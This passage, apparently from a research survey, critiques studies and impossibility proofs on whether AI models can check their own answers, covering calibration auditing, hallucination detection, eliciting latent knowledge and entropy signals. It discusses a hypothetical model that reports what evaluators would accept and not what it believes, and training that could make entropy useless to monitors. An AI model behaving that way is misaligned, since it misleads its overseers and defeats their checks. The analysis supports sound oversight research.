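| Reward for the most common answer | The model's initial majority | Any error that most attempts share |
| Consensus and Bayesian decoding games | The model's starting beliefs | Any error that both players lean towards |
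| Chen and colleagues | Answer keys | Mistakes in the key, or right answers with bad reasoning |
| Shao and colleagues | Expert grades, then automatic grades | Faults that the experts or the checkers miss |

The first two anchors are available for any question but use only information already in the model. Answer keys and expert grades add outside information, but only for the questions that have them. Training on those questions helps with others only if the model's skill at judging its answers carries over.

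The ability to judge answers carries over to new mathematics problems. In both studies, the models judged their answers to the test problems without an answer key or reference proof. The models that Chen and colleagues trained on their own answers also became better at judging another model's answers. But the test problems resembled the training problems, and people knew how to grade them. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for larger models or for subjects other than mathematics.

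Neither study shows that a model trained this way can judge its answers in a subject where its training had no anchor. Researchers could test this by training a model to judge its answers in mathematics and then measuring how often it accepts its own wrong answers to medical questions with known answers. There is reason to expect the model to judge medical answers less well, because wrong ones may come from false beliefs, which rechecking does little to expose.

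## What do the impossibility proofs rule out?

Experiments test a checker only on the questions that researchers tried. Several recent papers instead try to prove limits that apply to any model, whatever its size or training. Each proof describes situations in which the checker has the same information but should reach different conclusions, so any conclusion it reaches is wrong in at least one of them. How much the proof rules out depends on whether all these situations could occur and whether the checker would have the same information in each.

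### The study that may not exist

Mason and Anand, who found that four small models reported more confidence in their wrong answers, also offer a theoretical explanation. Their example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. The honest reply is to state the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and to abstain in world B, where it doesn't.

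The first theorem concerns a model whose reply depends only on the question. Such a model replies with the same probabilities in both worlds. Suppose honesty requires the proper reply at least 90% of the time. To be honest in both worlds, the model would have to give the study's conclusion at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time. These add up to at least 180%, but the total cannot exceed 100%, so no such model is honest in both worlds. The same contradiction arises for any required level above 50%.

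The theorem depends on the model being the same in both worlds. But a real model learns from text written in the actual world. If the study exists, its abstract and papers that cite it may be in the training data, so training in world A would produce a different model from training in world B. Taken literally, the theorem also applies to a printed encyclopedia. The same pages cannot be right both in a world where Australia's capital is Canberra and in one where it is Sydney, but they can still be right about the actual world.

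The theorem does apply if no trace of the study reached the model, for example because the study appeared after training ended. The model can still say that it knows of no such study, and this reply is honest in the ordinary sense in both worlds. Mason and Anand's definition counts the reply as a failure in world A because it requires the correct answer whenever one exists. Their theorem therefore shows that a model cannot know everything, which is weaker than showing that it cannot be honest.

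### A supervisor who cannot afford to check

The second theorem lets the model read retrieved documents, so it could reply differently in the two worlds. During training, a supervisor rewards each reply and checks a claim only if the check fits a fixed budget. Suppose the model writes that Yamamoto found faster decay in older cells, and checking this would exceed the budget. The supervisor sees the same question and the same unchecked claim in both worlds, so it gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no training on such rewards can teach the model to make the claim in world A and abstain in world B.

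| Premise | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Checking the claim costs more than the budget | Factors, quotations and many formal proofs are cheap to check |
| The supervisor knows nothing else about the world | A specialist may know that there is no such study |
| Each training update depends only on what the supervisor sees | The update also depends on the documents the model read, which differ between the worlds |
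| Training on other questions does not help | The model may learn a general rule from claims that the supervisor can check |

The last row matters most in practice. If the supervisor can check 1,000 other studies and rewards the model for abstaining whenever a search finds nothing, the model may learn that rule. It could then follow the rule for Yamamoto's study as well, but we would need experiments to find out whether it does.

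Mason and Anand checked their theorems in Lean, but the formal version of the second theorem proves only that the training updates are equal, and it assumes that updates depend only on the supervisor's observation. They acknowledge that their argument from equal updates to the impossibility of learning honesty is informal. They also exclude retraining a model for honesty from the paper's scope, even though this theorem is about learning and the abstract extends the results to any training procedure.

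Another result shows that if each judge in a chain sees only the previous judge's output, later judges cannot have more information about the answer than the first one had. As Mason and Anand point out, this doesn't cover a second judge who reads the original answer or searches for the study.

The theorem assumes a supervisor who cannot check the model's claim. It shows only that a reward that is the same whether the model knows the claim or invents it cannot, by itself, teach the model to treat the two cases differently. For that supervisor, the message has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely in either case. Since the theorem assumes the supervisor cannot check the claim, it is no evidence that models' answers are uncheckable in general.

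### Training with perfect feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful result, which holds even if every reward during training is correct. They study how to train a model to report its beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. In their example, a model reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody has measured sunshine.

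Training could produce a model that reports what it believes, or one that reports what its evaluators would judge to be true. The two give the same answers and earn the same rewards as long as the evaluators are right. Suppose a rain gauge later jams and shows heavy rain on a dry day, and the evaluators trust the gauge. If both models can infer from the other measurements that the day was dry, the first reports a dry day and the second reports rain.

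Training that rewards behaviour cannot distinguish an honest model from another that behaves identically throughout training, so it cannot guarantee an honest model. The theorem does not establish how likely the other model is, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. It does show that ordinary testing will miss the difference when the checker makes the same mistakes as the evaluators, because the two models disagree only where the checker is wrong.

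### Calibration without an answer key

A model's *calibration error* is the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that no method can determine this error in every case without labels showing which answers are right.

For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. The table shows three possibilities for how many are right.

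| Case | Right, of 50 answers at 90% | Right, of 50 answers at 60% | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

If an auditor has only the questions, answers and confidences, and these are the same in every case, the auditor must give the same estimate each time. An estimate of 0.25 is as good as any, but it is still off by 0.25 in cases 1 and 3.

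Wang puts the unavoidable worst-case error in estimating any model's calibration error at 0.5. The proof gets this number by adding up to 100 percentage points to the accuracy that the model's confidence implies, which would often put accuracy above 100%. The argument still works if it subtracts from that accuracy instead. If a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error could be anything from 0 to 0.9, so any estimate could be off by at least 0.45.

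A model's confidence can be a useful signal even when its calibration error is unknown. In cases 1 and 2, the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones about equally well, although the model is perfectly calibrated in one case and badly overconfident in the other. In case 3, the ranking is reversed. An auditor needs labels to rule out case 3, so the theorem's reasoning also applies to measuring AUROC. The theorem limits what an auditor can learn without labels, but it doesn't establish whether the model's confidence is informative.

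In Wang's own data, three large open models were right more often when they were more confident, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95 on 14,042 MMLU questions. Confidence was a much less reliable guide to the size of the calibration gap. Across five sets of questions, most of the correlations between confidence and the gap were not statistically significant, although the paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 89% in another. These correlations are calculated from answers grouped by confidence, and some of the reported p-values match what only three groups would produce. With so few groups, even a strong relationship could fail to reach significance.

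Wang extends the theorem to language models acting as judges, however capable they are. This goes too far, because the proof needs the same answer to the same question to be right in one case and wrong in another, and "83 × 97 = 8051" is always right. A judge that can multiply can label that answer correctly from the question and answer alone. For facts about the world, a judge may have learned the truth from its training data. The theorem applies to a judge only if everything the judge knows and can calculate is consistent with both cases.

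With labels, an auditor can estimate the calibration error, but may need many of them. According to Wang, the uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to

(L × ε / m)^(1/3),

where ε is the share of wrong answers, m is the number of labelled answers and L limits how quickly the gap can change with confidence. For a model with ε = 0.16 and L = 1.4 on all the MMLU questions, this gives about 0.025, compared with about 0.006 for estimating accuracy. Accurate models are hard to audit because their errors are rare. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, an auditor who labels 1,000 will find only one error on average. Choosing which confidence levels to label, instead of labelling answers at random, reduces the uncertainty to roughly √(ε/m). On MMLU, this method estimated the calibration error to within about 0.01 using 2,000 labels.

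### Learning the truth from true statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a program, the detector, can find out if a model ever makes false statements. A world is defined as a set of true statements. The detector knows which worlds are possible but not which one is actual. It sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can test whether the model would make a given statement. The detector succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes and stays correct, even if it never knows when this has happened.

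Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world, all of them are true, and in each of the others exactly one is false. The model outputs every statement. If a detector has been given a million true statements and number 7 is not among them, it cannot determine whether 7 is false or has not come up yet.

An opponent who controls the order of the list can keep the detector from ever settling on the right verdict. The opponent holds back statement 1 until the detector concludes that the model makes an error. A successful detector must eventually conclude this, because the list would look the same if statement 1 were false. The opponent then shows statement 1 and does the same with another statement. If this continues, every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model makes no errors, yet the detector repeatedly concludes that it does.

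Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when a program could work out the actual world from the same examples. Computer scientists have studied the program's task since the 1960s as a model of learning a language from correct sentences. One direction of the proof is simple because a program that has identified the actual world can check the model's statements against it. For the other direction, the program tests each possible world by running the detector on a model that outputs every statement true in that world. The examples eventually rule out any world that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any world that contains a false one, so only the actual world remains.

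In 1980, Dana Angluin showed when this kind of learning is possible. Each possible world needs a finite set of true statements that no smaller possible world contains in full. In the example, the world in which everything is true has no such set, because any finite set of statements is also true in a world where some other statement is false. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses a collection of this kind, made up of the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. Even the *regular languages*, sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize, do not meet the condition, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes.

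Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. Each time one appears, the detector tests whether the model would make that statement. If the model makes any false statement, that statement will eventually appear with its label, and the detector will find the error.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on human feedback. But the method needs correct labels, and raters who cannot check an answer may label a convincing falsehood as correct. The method also works by looking statements up, so it cannot assess an answer that nobody has labelled. It may take arbitrarily long to find an error, and until it does, it reports that there are none. The paper leaves open how many labels a detector would need and what happens if some are wrong.

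Both theorems are about whether a model *ever* makes a false statement, which current models obviously do. A user wants to know whether one particular answer is right, and can benefit from a checker that is sometimes mistaken. Neither theorem rules out a check that is ten times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. When answers can be checked, the checker can also produce labels itself. For example, it can multiply out a proposed factorization and label it wrong if the product doesn't match the original number.

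### Signals outside the text

A checker could also look beyond the text at how the model produced it. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The *entropy* of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

measures how spread out they are. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06.

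Mason and Anand measured entropy for their four models' replies to 200 questions, half of which had no answer. Entropy reached a pooled AUC of 0.757, while no feature of the text exceeded 0.70. When they used entropy to choose which 30% of replies to check, final accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when they chose by length. For five other models, some much larger, they computed entropy from only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

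As with the paper's other signals, this AUC compares questions that have an answer with questions that don't, not right answers with wrong ones. The paper also contradicts itself, describing plausible inventions as having high entropy in one figure and low entropy in another.

The first theorem about Yamamoto's study also applies to entropy. If the same model receives the same question in both worlds, its entropy is the same in both. Entropy and text can both be informative in practice because training makes a model depend on the actual world, which the theorem leaves out. The experiment therefore suggests that entropy was a better signal than the text features in this test, but not that it avoids a limit that applies to text.

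The model wrote invented references such as "Smith et al., 2024" with lower entropy than real ones, because invented references are easy to produce and real ones contain rare details. A checker who treated high entropy as a sign of invention would therefore suspect the real citations first. Mason and Anand's remedy was to look up whether the source exists.

Refusals also make entropy a worse guide to which questions are unanswerable. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may write it with as little entropy as a well-known fact, so the problem grows as models learn to decline more unanswerable questions. It matters less to a checker who can read the reply and set refusals aside.

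Other internal signals may work better, but someone still has to find out what they mean. Karbasi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's internal states using sentences labelled true or false. The classifier did much better than methods based on the model's probabilities. Wang also proves that measuring calibration requires labels even with full access to a model, unless that access narrows the possible shapes of the calibration gap. Many users lack this access because companies often release only the text of a reply.

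An internal signal may also become less reliable once developers train on it. Mason and Anand argue that ordinary training links entropy to correctness, but the invented citations are already an exception, and training on entropy itself could weaken the link further. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If training changes these to 0.98 and 0.02, a model that always writes the most likely token gives the same answer, but its entropy falls from 0.67 to about 0.1. A reward for low entropy would encourage this change whether the answer was right or wrong. Entropy could then become as uninformative as the words "I am certain". Mason and Anand did not test this and list it as an open problem.
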